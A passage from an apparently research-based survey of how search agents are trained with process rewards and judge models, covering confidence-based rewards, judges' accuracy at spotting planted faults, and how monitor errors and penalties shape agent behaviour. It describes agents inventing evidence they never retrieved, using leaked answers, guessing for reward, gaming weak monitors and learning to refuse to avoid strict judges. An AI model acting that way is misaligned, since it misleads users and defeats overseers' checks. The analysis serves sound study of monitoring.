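However, two correct answers out of four are weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose the model guesses between Copenhagen and Aalborg with equal probability each time. It gets at least two of four right with probability 11/16, or 69%, so SAAS would usually classify the question as needing no search.

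The penalty is then small, but normalisation magnifies it. Suppose all four runs with the search tool answer correctly, three after one search and one by guessing. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 1. SAAS normalises these four separately from the runs without the tool, so the guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and each researched answer gets −0.58. Training would push the agent strongly towards guessing on a question it gets right only half the time.

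### Measuring how sure the agent is

A more direct way to tell knowledge from luck is to measure the model's confidence. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, from October 2026, takes this approach. Its agent ends every step with a short conclusion, such as "Utzon was born in Copenhagen". During training, the method removes this conclusion, has the model write new ones from the same point, and calculates how improbable the model found its own words:

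U = −(average log-probability per token)

A low U means that the model's uncertainty about its wording was low, but the conclusion can still be false. Before training, the researchers therefore collected 50,000 points at which an agent had searched, sampled 32 conclusions at each without showing the model the search results, and had another language model mark them right or wrong. They fitted a curve f to this data to convert average uncertainty into an estimated chance of being right, R = f(U).

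The reward for a step depends on whether the agent searched. A step without a search earns

S = R − b

where b is the value of the curve at the average uncertainty in the calibration data. A step with a search earns

S = R with the search results − R without them

The method averages these scores over the run and adds them to the reward with a weight of 0.2. Suppose b is 0.6. An agent that is 90% reliable on Utzon's birthplace earns +0.3 for answering from memory, and one that is 30% reliable earns −0.3. If the less reliable agent searches and the biography raises its reliability to 90%, the search earns +0.6.

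This distinguishes a lucky guess from knowledge, but the difference in reward is small. For a right answer in a correctly formatted run, the answer and format rewards add up to 1. With the score, the reliable answer from memory earns 1.06 and the lucky guess 0.94, while a wrong answer loses 0.8 however the agent reached it. In a group with both right and wrong runs, training would still reinforce the lucky guess.

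The reward may also penalize the most valuable searches, those that uncover the model's mistakes. Suppose the model is confident that Utzon was born in Aalborg, then finds a biography that correctly gives Copenhagen. If the conflict leaves it less certain than before, R falls and the search earns a negative score. Estimates that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a question where the model has the fact wrong.

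The researchers tested the estimates on the trained agent, using GPT-5.6 Luna to judge conclusions at 10,000 searches. Accuracy was higher where estimated reliability was higher, and it improved more where reliability had increased more. So the curve remained useful after training, although the method still relies partly on a judge, since a language model labelled the data behind it.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, simply ask the model. At each decision, they take the question and the search history and ask for a yes or no on whether the model can answer confidently. The belief score is

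b = P(yes) − P(no)

which runs from −1 to 1. (This b is unrelated to the reference value above.) A decision is consistent if the model answers when b is positive or searches when it is negative. If C is the share of consistent decisions in a run and O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = O × (1 + 0.1 × C)

Under this method, an answer is premature if the agent gives it despite a negative belief, and a search is unnecessary if the agent runs it despite a positive one. The agent also has to check a randomly proposed action, either searching or answering, before it chooses its own.

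The answer gate matters because an agent can be consistent and wrong. When Qi and colleagues also rewarded consistency in runs with wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6% and searches per question fell from 1.60 to 1.12.

GLM-5.1, a language model that played no part in training, read the finished test runs to check whether premature answers had become rarer. It marked an answer as premature if the agent should clearly have searched again first. The rate was 30.1% for MetaRAG and 35.6% for GiGPO, a training method that assigns credit to individual steps without measuring the agent's belief.

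That is a real reduction, but nearly a third of answers were still premature. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the belief reward. MetaRAG made 1.60 searches per question, compared with 1.32 for GiGPO, and the extra searching alone could make answers less premature. Without the belief reward, the requirement to check a proposed action made the agent search even more, at 2.14 searches per question. Adding the belief reward reduced searching, so the check may account for much of the improvement. Qi and colleagues didn't have the outside judge assess the version without the belief reward.

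### Results against outcome-only training

The closest available comparisons with outcome-only training have mixed results. The papers measure accuracy differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Model size | Accuracy, outcome reward only | Accuracy with the method | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASES | 7 billion | 48.4 | 50.3 | – |
| AutoSearch | 7 billion | 46.8 | 48.0 | 2.36 → 1.27 |
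| SAAS | 7 billion | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 → 0.97 |
| *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* | 3 billion | 61.2 | 65.9 | – |
| MetaRAG | 3 billion | 41.9 | 41.7 | 2.14 → 1.60 |

The OASES figures are averages over the three benchmarks above. Its gain is less certain because the paper also gives a lower score for the full method on 2WikiMultihopQA, 58.1 instead of 59.7, which would nearly eliminate the improvement there. AutoSearch is compared with Search-R1, which differs from it in more than the process reward. The version MetaRAG is compared with keeps the check on proposed actions and lacks only the belief reward.

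The clearest benefit is fewer searches. SAAS cut them by two thirds and lost 1.5 points on average, but it lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, where questions require two facts. Of the methods here, only the reliability method improved accuracy by a large amount, and much of that gain depends on its calibration curve. With the model's raw confidence instead, accuracy was 61.9%, barely above outcome-only training.

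Judge-free methods also compare reasonably well with HiPRAG, which uses language-model judges to detect unnecessary and missing searches. With the same training data and retrieval settings, the 7-billion-parameter agent in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* scored 69.3% to HiPRAG's 67.2% and made 7% fewer searches. SAAS scored 48.7% to HiPRAG's 49.8% but made fewer than half as many searches. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy and cost therefore has no strong reason to pay for a judge during training.

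Most of these tests use short questions that need only a few searches of Wikipedia. When Qi and colleagues tried their 7-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 3.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 2.7% for GiGPO. Both scores are too low to show whether the method would help on long research tasks.

### Why early answers are safe and lucky ones get through

Of the three views, this one protects justified early answers best because it uses no separate standard for a proper search. A grader may require a citation for every clue or a search for every part of the question, whereas these methods measure what the model could answer at a given point. Once run B has found the biography, another search can't improve its trial answer, so both AutoSearch and SAAS would penalise the agent for continuing.

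The same test lets lucky guesses through if a correct trial answer is enough to pass. In SAAS, run C can even become the standard for efficiency, because it reached the right answer with no searches. After outcome-only training, the agents in that study searched on every question they could have answered from memory. SAAS treats these searches as a fault, and reduced the rate to 46% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Someone who wants every answer to rest on retrieved evidence would consider that reduction a step backwards.

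Confidence measures only partly close this gap. In the group of five runs, suppose MetaRAG finds every decision consistent except the guess in run C, which the agent made while doubting that it could answer. The rewards are 1.1 for A, B and D, 1 for C and 0 for E. C's advantage is still +0.32, compared with +0.56 for A and B, so training reinforces the guess even though MetaRAG detected the doubt. If the agent is confident in its guess, C gets the same reward as A.

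The model's uncertainty is only a weak guide to which questions it can answer, and training seems to have preserved that signal without strengthening it much. Qi and colleagues measured how well the uncertainty of their trained 7-billion-parameter model separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 60.2, compared with 59.5 for the untrained model and 58.5 for Search-R1.

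Most of these methods also need a reference answer to calculate the process reward, which restricts them to questions with a short, known answer. Outcome training needs one too, though. The belief score and the reliability estimate don't use the reference answer for the question being scored, so a developer could in principle measure them on open-ended tasks. But MetaRAG still multiplies its belief reward by correctness, and the agent performed worse without this multiplication.

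People who hold this view can also defend answering from memory when the model's knowledge is reliable. But a user who wants to check the answer needs a source, and none of these five rewards gives the agent credit for showing one. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't supervise whether the agent's stated reasoning is faithful.

A related method shows that training can require evidence without using a judge. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), the agent has to extract facts from its search results and save them in a store. The software groups facts with the same meaning and values each group by how often runs containing it succeed:

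V = (S + ε)/(N + 2ε) − group success rate

Here N is the number of runs that contain the fact, S is the number of those that answered correctly, and ε keeps a single success from counting too heavily. Suppose four of eight runs succeed, and three of those four found Utzon's biography, while no failed run did. The fact is then worth nearly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if ε is small. An answer given with an empty store earns no outcome reward, even if it is correct.

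Unlike the other methods, this stops the simplest form of run C. The agent can still make one search, save an irrelevant fact and then guess. That fact would earn little, but a correct guess would keep its outcome reward. The copied answer in run D would earn even more, because "Utzon was born in Copenhagen" has the same value whether it came from a biography or an answer sheet.

A developer could also tell the model to base its trial answers only on the retrieved text. A remembered answer would then score 0 until the agent found a page that supported it, and that page would earn the credit. But the model may not comply. If it remembers "Copenhagen", it can give that answer after reading an irrelevant page, and the scoring program only checks whether the answer matches the reference. Checking whether the page supports the answer would again require a judge to read both.

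## How accurately monitors judge a research run

The three views rest on different expectations of how well one model can judge another's research. Grading a whole search is harder than spotting known shortcuts. The case for training without a judge gets stronger the less accurate judges are.

Published accuracy figures range from 0% to 96%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the judging task and the runs judged.

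### Planting one fault in a good run

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. This is unsatisfying for long research runs because people disagree about them, and because a preference for one report over another doesn't show which faults the judge missed. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges on faults that the researchers planted.

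The team, based at Yale and IBM, started from runs and reports by capable research agents. A language model rewrote one step of a run, or one passage of a report, to introduce a particular fault, leaving the rest unchanged. The new text had to be as fluent as the old, so that a judge couldn't detect the change from length or style. Two annotators then checked that the fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After this check, 472 pairs of original and altered versions remained.

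In one run about dark matter, the agent read the results of the XENONnT experiment and then searched for a second experiment, PandaX-4T. In the altered version, it searches for XENONnT again. In the altered version of another run, the agent is planning an answer about tax rates and cites a Congressional Budget Office study that it never retrieved.

Each judge scored the two versions separately, rating several qualities on short scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A judge succeeded if the original got the higher score, and a tie counted as a miss. The table shows the results by class of fault, with the median of the 14 judges in the last column.

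| Where the fault is | What was planted | Pairs | Best judge | Median judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reflection that doesn't say what is missing | 40 | 57.5% | 18% |
| Reasoning | Repeating an earlier search | 29 | 48.3% | 22% |
| Reasoning | Ignoring retrieved evidence or inventing evidence | 71 | 38.0% | 20% |
| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% | 32% |
| Tool use | Dropped conditions, wrong search terms, irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% | 24% |
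| Tool use | Claims that the cited source or the results don't support | 54 | 51.9% | 22% |
| Report | Incomplete or off-topic content | 58 | 43.1% | 31% |
| Report | False, unsupported or wrongly cited claims | 83 | 51.8% | 32% |
| Report | Poor writing | 30 | 50.0% | 30% |
| Report | Contradictions and gaps in the argument | 29 | 65.5% | 40% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the best judge across all reasoning faults, with 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex was best on tool use, with 54.5%, and on reports, with 47.5%. Qwen3-32B caught none of the 140 reasoning faults.

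These results are bad, but they count ties as failures, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than chance. A judge that scored at random, without ties, would prefer the original about half the time, so Qwen3-32B's zero almost certainly means that it gave both versions the same score nearly every time. The two runs differ in only one step, and a judge that rates four qualities in whole numbers from 1 to 5 might notice a repeated search and still see no reason to lower any rating by a full point. *Time to REFLECT* doesn't separate ties from cases where the judge preferred the faulty version, although a tie gives training no information and a reversed preference gives it false information.

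The faults also vary in importance. One altered report has "admit" where the grammar requires "admits", which a monitor of research conduct can safely overlook. In another, two citation numbers are swapped, so both claims cite the wrong source. A third replaces selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound, and a judge could hardly notice the change without knowing the subject or checking the source.

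A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it judged. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 53.0% of the tool-use faults but only 19.3% of the reasoning faults, whereas GPT-OSS-120B caught 27.3% and 45.7%. On reports, the small GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5.4, at 43.5% against 38.0%. The stronger models released since would probably do better on average, but a developer can't choose a monitor from a general ranking and has to test it on the faults that matter. (The one impressive figure in the table, 90.9% for wrong tools, is ten pairs out of eleven. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%.)

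### Taking the agent's word for it

The row on ignored and invented evidence matters most for deciding whether an answer is justified, because an agent that describes evidence it never found can make a guess look like research. Even the best judge missed 62% of the faults in that row.

This also happens without anyone planting it. In one of the natural runs in *Time to REFLECT*, the agent investigated whether the gene p53 regulates another gene, myc, in fruit flies. It couldn't open most of the pages it tried, so it worked from search snippets. Its answer stated that recent large-scale genomic experiments had confirmed its conclusion, but it had retrieved no such experiments.

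To catch this, a judge has to check the whole record and confirm that something is missing. If the judge relies on the agent's own summary, the answer will look well supported. The low detection rates are consistent with judges often accepting such summaries, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish this from inattention when reading a long text.

None of the fault classes covers answering too early. The closest are incomplete coverage in the final report and reflection that doesn't identify what is missing. The median judge caught 18% of the reflection faults. A run like C, in which the agent guesses without searching, should be easier to catch than any of the planted faults. An agent that has checked two of three conditions and writes as if it had checked them all is harder to catch.

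### Judging when to stop

The closest evidence on stopping comes from agents that read software. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) had an agent explore real software projects and describe, for example, how a project is organised or where its risks lie. No test can show that such a description is correct, so the agent has to decide when it has understood enough.

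Three models from different Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7) rated 407 of these accounts on four-point scales. One scale, which the paper calls termination calibration, measured whether the agent had stopped at the right point. A human annotator also rated 50 accounts on each scale.

| Rating | All three judges chose the same label | Two judges agreed exactly, on average | Judges' combined verdict matched the human exactly | Within one point of the human | Weighted kappa with the human |
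|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion address the task? | 45.2% | 60.7% | 44% | 84% | 0.55 |
| Does the record support the conclusion? | 43.5% | 62.2% | 54% | 98% | 0.12 |
| Did the agent stop at the right point? | 20.4% | 44.0% | 40% | 88% | 0.24 |

The judges agreed least about stopping. All three chose the same label for only about 83 of the 407 accounts, or about 20%. If they had picked labels at random, with each equally likely, all three would have matched about 6% of the time, so they had some common basis for their choices, but a limited one.

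Scores within one point of each other are common on a four-point scale, so the 88% figure is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. Two people choosing labels at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time, and a judge that always answered 3 would miss only when the human chose 1. Weighted kappa, which allows for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was just 0.24.

Part of the disagreement is a difference in strictness. MiniMax-M2.7 gave an average of 2.63 for stopping, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which Zhuo and Liu included in a wider comparison, gave 3.65 on the same scale. Strictness matters less in training if the judge is equally strict with every run in a group, because taking a point off all of them leaves their advantages the same.

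The rating for support in the record may be a bigger problem. The judges agreed with each other on it fairly often, but their ratings did not correlate positively with the human's (−0.14). This rating is also the closest of the three to the standard of evidence a monitor needs to decide whether an answer is justified.

The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. The annotator spent about 67 minutes on roughly 150 of the items, or 27 seconds each, which isn't enough to check a conclusion against a long record. The judges could have been right more often than the annotator. The exact match of 54% also suggests that many accounts may have received similar scores from the annotator and the judges, in which case a few differences can make the correlation negative. The study shows that nobody has yet established a reliable rating for these questions, so it can't measure how often the judges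 were wrong.

Zhuo and Liu also tried acting on such verdicts while the agent was still working. A panel of judge models watched 24 runs, and a coach model could reject the agent's conclusion as premature or poorly supported. The agent took 2.5 times as many turns and visited 3.4 times as many files. Towards the end, it mostly offered one conclusion after another, and the coach rejected them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for support in the record fell to a median of about 0.68, from a range of about 0.85 to 0.95. The rating for stopping barely changed.

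If those scores are right, telling an agent that it had stopped too soon made it do more work and reach worse conclusions. But the scores come from the rating that agreed least with the human. It is safer to conclude only that the judges detected no improvement from the extra work.

### Length and shared opinions

A judge might also favor long runs because they look thorough, which would be a serious fault in a monitor that has to accept run B. Zhuo and Liu's data appear at first to show this bias. Agents that took more turns got better ratings for when they stopped (correlation 0.26), and longer conclusions got better ratings for addressing the task (correlation 0.53).

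These correlations mostly disappear after controlling for the model that wrote the conclusion, the task, the project and the instructions. The number of turns then explains only a further 0.2% of the variation in the stopping rating, and the length of the conclusion explains only a further 1.6% of the variation in the other rating. Qwen3.5's conclusions averaged 323 words and GPT-4.1's averaged 97, so the simple correlations largely reflect differences between models.

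This adjustment could hide a real bias, since a judge that preferred Qwen3.5 for its long conclusions would appear to prefer the model itself. But GRPO compares runs by the same model on the same question, so the adjusted figures are the relevant ones. They give little reason to expect these judges to strongly prefer length, though they don't rule out such a preference when judging research agents, whose runs differ in length for other reasons.

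The ratings also show why agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. On all three scales, the models agreed more with each other than with the human.

| Rating | Correlation between judges | Correlation between judges and the human |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the task | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Supported by the record | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Stopped at the right point | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Zhuo and Liu suggest that the judges may share assumptions, or that they may all be better than a hurried person at cross-checking a long record. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the judges do share assumptions, adding more of them increases confidence in the same mistakes.

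### Why method papers report over 90%

The papers that use judges in training report much higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues, whose CW-GRPO method divides a successful run's credit among its searches, compared their judge with a human annotator on 97 search rounds and found that the two agreed on 93 (95.9%).

The sample is small enough to need a confidence interval. If p is the observed agreement, n the number of rounds and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, which works well for proportions close to 100%, runs between

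(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 93/97 and n = 97, this gives 90% to 98%, so chance in the choice of rounds can't explain the gap between 93/97 and the figures in *Time to REFLECT*. The gap is more surprising because the CW-GRPO judge is GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that caught 45.7% of the planted reasoning faults and 27.3% of the planted tool-use faults.

The model's task was very different in the two tests. In CW-GRPO, it judges whether a single search round returned new and relevant information and whether the reasoning was sound, answering yes or no to each. It doesn't have to weigh one mistake against twenty good steps. It also doesn't have to detect a subtle change, because a search that found something new usually looks quite different from one that didn't.

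The rounds were also comparatively easy because they all came from successful runs, where the evidence usually supports the right conclusion and the agent has usually read it correctly. The judge agreed with the annotator on 87 of the 89 rounds where the annotator was highly confident, and on six of the eight less certain ones. Eight rounds are too few for a reliable estimate, but agreement would probably have been lower in a sample with more doubtful rounds.

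Long runs seem to contain more of the difficult material:

| Searches in the run | Rounds that met both criteria, according to the annotator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 17 of 20 |
| 3 | 18 of 30 |
| 4 or more | 18 of 42 |

Wang and colleagues also revised the judge's instructions during the calibration to make them less ambiguous. They seem to have used the same 97 rounds for the revisions and the final measurement. If so, the result overstates how accurately the judge would assess new rounds. Using a fresh sample for the final measurement would have avoided this.

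The sample may not have been typical. The annotator rejected 39 of the 97 rounds (40%), and the judge disagreed on only four, so the judge must have rejected at least 36%. In training, only 14% of the search rounds in successful runs lost their credit. Some of the difference may come from runs in which no round qualified, because CW-GRPO then divides the credit evenly and no round drops to zero. The sample may also have contained more long runs than training did.

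None of this shows whether the judge can recognise a premature answer, because the 97 rounds are all searches. Wang and colleagues explain that overconfidence usually appears when the agent answers, and their method doesn't redistribute credit for that step.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for an even narrower task. In this method, a search earns a reward for each required fact that it is the first to find. Each training question comes with a list of these facts, for example that a certain tour ended in 2012. The judge reads the list and the numbered passages the agent retrieved, and for each fact names the earliest passage that states it.

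Human reviewers checked ten runs with 67 facts. The judge was right about whether a fact had support 91.0% of the time, and right about the first supporting passage 94.0% of the time. It is odd that the second figure is higher, since a judge that is wrong about whether a fact has support will usually be wrong about the passage too. Luo and colleagues may have calculated the second figure on fewer facts.

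For 61 correct verdicts out of 67, the Wilson interval is 82% to 96%, but this assumes the verdicts are independent. The facts come from only ten runs, and a confusing page can cause several errors in the same run. If the correlation between verdicts on the same run were 0.2, the 67 facts would be equivalent to about 31 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 76% to 97%.

Even a judge that is accurate about each fact can fail to show whether the answer was justified. Luo and colleagues found that, across eight runs on each of 320 training questions, correct runs had uncovered a median of 42% of the listed facts, compared with 26% for wrong runs. So at least half of the correct runs lacked more than half of the listed evidence. Some of those answers were probably guesses. For others, a few clues may have been enough, as in the question about the road in Kingston. A monitor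 that required every fact would reject both kinds.

These high figures are therefore compatible with the low ones from *Time to REFLECT*. Models are good at deciding whether a given passage states a given fact, but much worse at deciding how much a flaw somewhere in a long run should count. This favors the second view when its list of shortcuts is specific, and versions of the first view that break the grade into small checks. It also means that a developer can't assume an accuracy figure from one task holds for another.

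### Smaller questions and better information

The largest measured improvement comes from showing the judge less of the run. In a second experiment, *Time to REFLECT* gave judges a single step together with everything that came before it. These are the detection rates for reasoning faults:

| Judge | Whole run | Single step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 21.4 |
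| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 31.3 |

The gain is partly due to the design of the test. The judge saw only the step that the researchers had altered, so it didn't have to find that step in the run. A monitor in training has to judge every step, including the sound ones, and the experiment didn't measure how often judges would object to those. Even a monitor that wrongly flags only 5% of sound steps has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of flagging at least one step in a sound run of 20.

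Judging single steps also makes some faults harder to detect. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at detecting repeated searches when they saw one step, but better at detecting shallow reflection when they saw the whole run. Whether an agent has enough evidence to stop depends on everything it has read, so a monitor for premature answers needs the earlier record. It judges only one step per run, the final decision to answer.

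Written criteria help in some settings and hurt in others. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged single passages of reports, it caught 23.2% of the faults when it gave one overall score and 56.9% when it rated separate qualities. For single steps of a run, switching to separate ratings lowered Qwen3-32B's rate from 34.3% to 21.4% and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers suspect that weaker judges can't keep several ratings apart while following a long record. Asking the judge to reason before scoring also had mixed effects, mainly helping strong judges with reports.

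In the same study, the judge was most accurate when it reasoned first and compared two versions directly, which takes a lot of compute. Direct comparison avoids many of the ties that occur when each version is scored separately. But choosing the best of several versions was harder than judging one pair, particularly for whole runs. This matters for training because the monitor has to rank all the runs in a group.

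Extra information also makes the judge's task easier. Luo and colleagues give the judge a list of required facts, so it doesn't have to work out which facts a question requires. CriticSearch gives its judge the reference answer, which helped moderately, and HaPRL supplies a human search record. The evidence for human records is indirect, because HaPRL's gain was in the trained agent's accuracy, not the judge's.

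A reference answer can mislead a judge about whether the agent was right to stop, though. It shows that the guess in run C was correct, which the monitor should disregard. A list of required facts is less of a problem because the judge still has to find each fact in what the agent retrieved.

### Several judges and checks by software

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

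A majority vote is less likely than a single judge to catch a fault that most judges miss. Suppose each of three independent judges catches 46% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound runs. A majority vote would catch 44% of faults and flag about 3% of sound runs. Flagging a run whenever any judge objects would catch 84% of faults but also flag 27% of sound runs. The right rule depends on whether a missed fault or a false alarm does more harm.

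Zhuo and Liu measured a small gain from combining the judges' verdicts. For the rating on stopping, the combined verdict had a correlation of 0.32 with the human's, compared with 0.24 for the judges taken individually. For support in the record, combining the verdicts didn't help.

Software can check whether the agent opened the page it cites, and whether a quoted sentence appears there, more reliably than a model judge can, by comparing the text with the log. This check would have helped with the fruit-fly answer if the agent had been required to name the experiments it relied on.

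Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, apply this idea to agents that find and combine software tools. Before training, three models from different developers voted on which tools depend on the output of others, and a fourth broke ties. During training, a program compares the agent's stated plan with these labels and with the log, so the agent's account of its own work counts only as far as the log confirms it. A plan earns nothing if it lists a tool that the agent never retrieved, and half of its possible score depends on whether the planned calls succeeded in a workable order. The models do the difficult judging only once, and people can inspect the results.

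The equivalent for a research agent would be to have strong models list the conditions in each question before training and to have people check a sample of the lists. During training, a cheaper model would only need to match conditions to passages. Luo and colleagues used Qwen-Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, for the matching. Their check covered 67 facts, which is too few to show that a leading model is unnecessary, but it suggests that matching conditions is easier than listing them.

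Even accurate matching leaves errors in the final verdict. If each match is right 91% of the time and errors are independent, the monitor judges all three conditions of the film question correctly with probability 0.91³, or 75%. For a question with ten conditions, the probability falls to 39%. Grading the share of supported conditions reduces the effect of these errors, since one wrong match in ten changes the grade by only a tenth. But the decision to stop depends on whether every condition is supported, so a developer who wants to penalise premature answers would do better to act only when several conditions lack support.

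## What a monitor's mistakes teach the agent

Training repeats a monitor's mistakes over thousands of runs, and the agent adapts to them. If the monitor sometimes mistakes a good short run for a guess, the agent may learn to search longer than it needs to, or to stop answering. The three views differ on whether a developer can penalise shortcuts without causing this.

### One wrong grade

Suppose the five runs on the Utzon question are scored with grades and an answer gate, and the monitor makes one mistake. It might grade run B, where one page held all the evidence, as a guess and give it 0.3 instead of 0.9. Or it might grade the guess in run C as research and give it 0.9 instead of 0.3.

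| Run | Advantage with correct grades | If B gets 0.3 | If C gets 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full search | +1.19 | +1.86 | +0.81 |
| B, one sufficient search | +1.19 | −0.06 | +0.81 |
| C, guess | −0.36 | −0.06 | +0.81 |
| D, leaked answer | −0.88 | −0.70 | −1.10 |
| E, careful but wrong | −1.13 | −1.02 | −1.34 |

The false alarm removes all of B's reinforcement, so training no longer encourages the agent to stop when one page is enough. It also raises A's advantage by more than half, which pushes the agent towards a long search on a question that didn't need one. Training also hardly discourages the guess any more.

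The guess gets +0.81 when the monitor misses the shortcut, compared with +0.5 when there is no monitor. It benefits from the lower reward for D, as does a shortcut missing from a monitor's list.

Fixed penalties have the same problem. If a penalty of 1 applies to B as well as C and D, A gets +2 and the other four runs get −0.5 each, so training discourages the sound early answer as much as the guess.

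### How large a penalty can be

A penalty on early answers has to be large enough to stop the agent from guessing but small enough that it still gives sound answers early. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the monitor catches a share d of premature answers and wrongly flags a share f of sound early ones, and each flagged run loses p. Let g be what the agent gains on average by guessing instead of searching further, and h what it gains by giving a sound answer early. The penalty costs a guess dp on average and a sound early answer fp. It therefore works only if dp > g and fp < h, or

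g/d < p < h/f

Suppose further searching reduces the reward by 0.05. A guess is right 60% of the time and more searching wouldn't help, so the agent gains g = 0.60 − (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.05 by guessing now instead of searching further. A sound early answer is right 90% of the time and more searching would raise that to 92%, so the agent gains h = 0.90 − (0.92 − 0.05) = 0.03 by stopping there.

| Guesses caught (d) | False alarms (f) | p must be above | p must be below |
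|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In the last row, no penalty works. A usable range exists only if f/d is below h/g, which is 0.6 here, so a monitor that catches 70% of guesses must wrongly flag fewer than 42% of sound early answers. Wong and colleagues set their probe for a 10% false-alarm rate, but on their programming task it flagged 39.7% of honest responses while catching 88% of the cheating. At those rates, the penalty p would have to be between 0.057 and 0.076.

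A bonus for stopping early, like the one in SLATE, widens the range because it adds the same amount to both gains. With a bonus of 0.05, the range is about 0.14 to 0.16 even for a monitor with f = 0.5.

In this example, further searching wouldn't make the guess more accurate. If searching would raise its accuracy from 60% to 90%, the agent would lose 0.25 on average by guessing, and a reward for correct answers would already discourage it. The penalty matters mainly when more research wouldn't make the answer more accurate but would give the user some evidence for it.

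The calculation also assumes that training responds to the size of the penalty. GRPO's normalisation often cancels that size, as it does with small grades. If five runs all answer correctly and the monitor flags one of them, that run gets an advantage of −2 whether the penalty p is 0.07 or 0.3. To keep a small penalty small, a developer has to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation.

### Learning to search too long

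Agents often search too long on long tasks, which makes false alarms on early answers more harmful. Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, studied agents that answer questions about a software project by exploring its files. They made the agents answer after every step and had a judge model score each answer. The average score levelled off while many agents went on exploring. In one run, the answer after the third tool call scored higher than the final answer, which came 26 calls later.

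Part of this habit comes from the examples that developers use to train agents. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in runs by a stronger model, and an agent that imitates every step of such a run also learns to continue after it has enough evidence. They cut each example at the earliest step with the highest score and added a short explanation of why the evidence was sufficient. Agents trained this way on their own runs made 11% to 33% fewer tool calls and mostly kept their scores.

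Agents trained only on final answers also pick up bad search habits, which a developer might want to penalise. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined three in agents trained on exact match: not searching at all, repeating a query, and sending a malformed or empty one. A 3-billion-parameter agent showed at least one of these habits in 23% of runs. The search results contained the right answer in 43% of those runs, compared with 64% of the others. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, these last two figures were 37% and 68%.

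These gaps probably overstate the harm the habits do, since an agent may repeat queries because a question is hard. The habits also don't explain most failures. Of the runs in which the smaller agent never retrieved the answer, two thirds showed none of them, and for the larger agent it was four fifths. (The paper reports an even wider gap in accuracy for the smaller agent, 20% against 52%, but those figures would imply an overall accuracy of about 44%, and the paper gives 36%.)

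The same study's method, DeSA, first rewards the agent only for retrieving text that contains the answer, and then only for answering correctly. The study also tested taking 0.2 off the reward of runs that showed a bad habit during the first stage. This penalty reduced the share of such runs at the end of that stage from 14.6% to 5.1%, but final accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 36.3% without the penalty. The penalised agent was already finding the answer less often after about 40 training steps.

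The difference of 1.6 points is small and may partly be chance. If it is real, the penalty may have made the agent less willing to try another query. A monitor's errors didn't cause the difference, because a program can detect a repeated or malformed query almost perfectly. The penalty was also unnecessary, because the second stage reduced the bad habits to 7.0% without it.

Developers have tried to limit such side effects with answer gates. *HiPRAG* (2025) warns that simple search penalties can make agents search too little, and gives its process bonus only to runs with a correct answer in the right format. *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards search effort only in runs whose answer received some reward, since an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches. But with this gate, run A can still get a larger bonus than run B for its extra searches, because both answers are correct. *AutoSearch*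 avoids this by penalizing searches made after the agent could already answer.

### Learning to refuse

An agent can also avoid a strict monitor's rejections by not answering. The most detailed evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of 814 training runs. The models answered short factual questions from memory, and the judge saw only the question and the answer. The study therefore tests answer grading rather than process monitoring, but it shows how a model generalises from a judge's false rejections.

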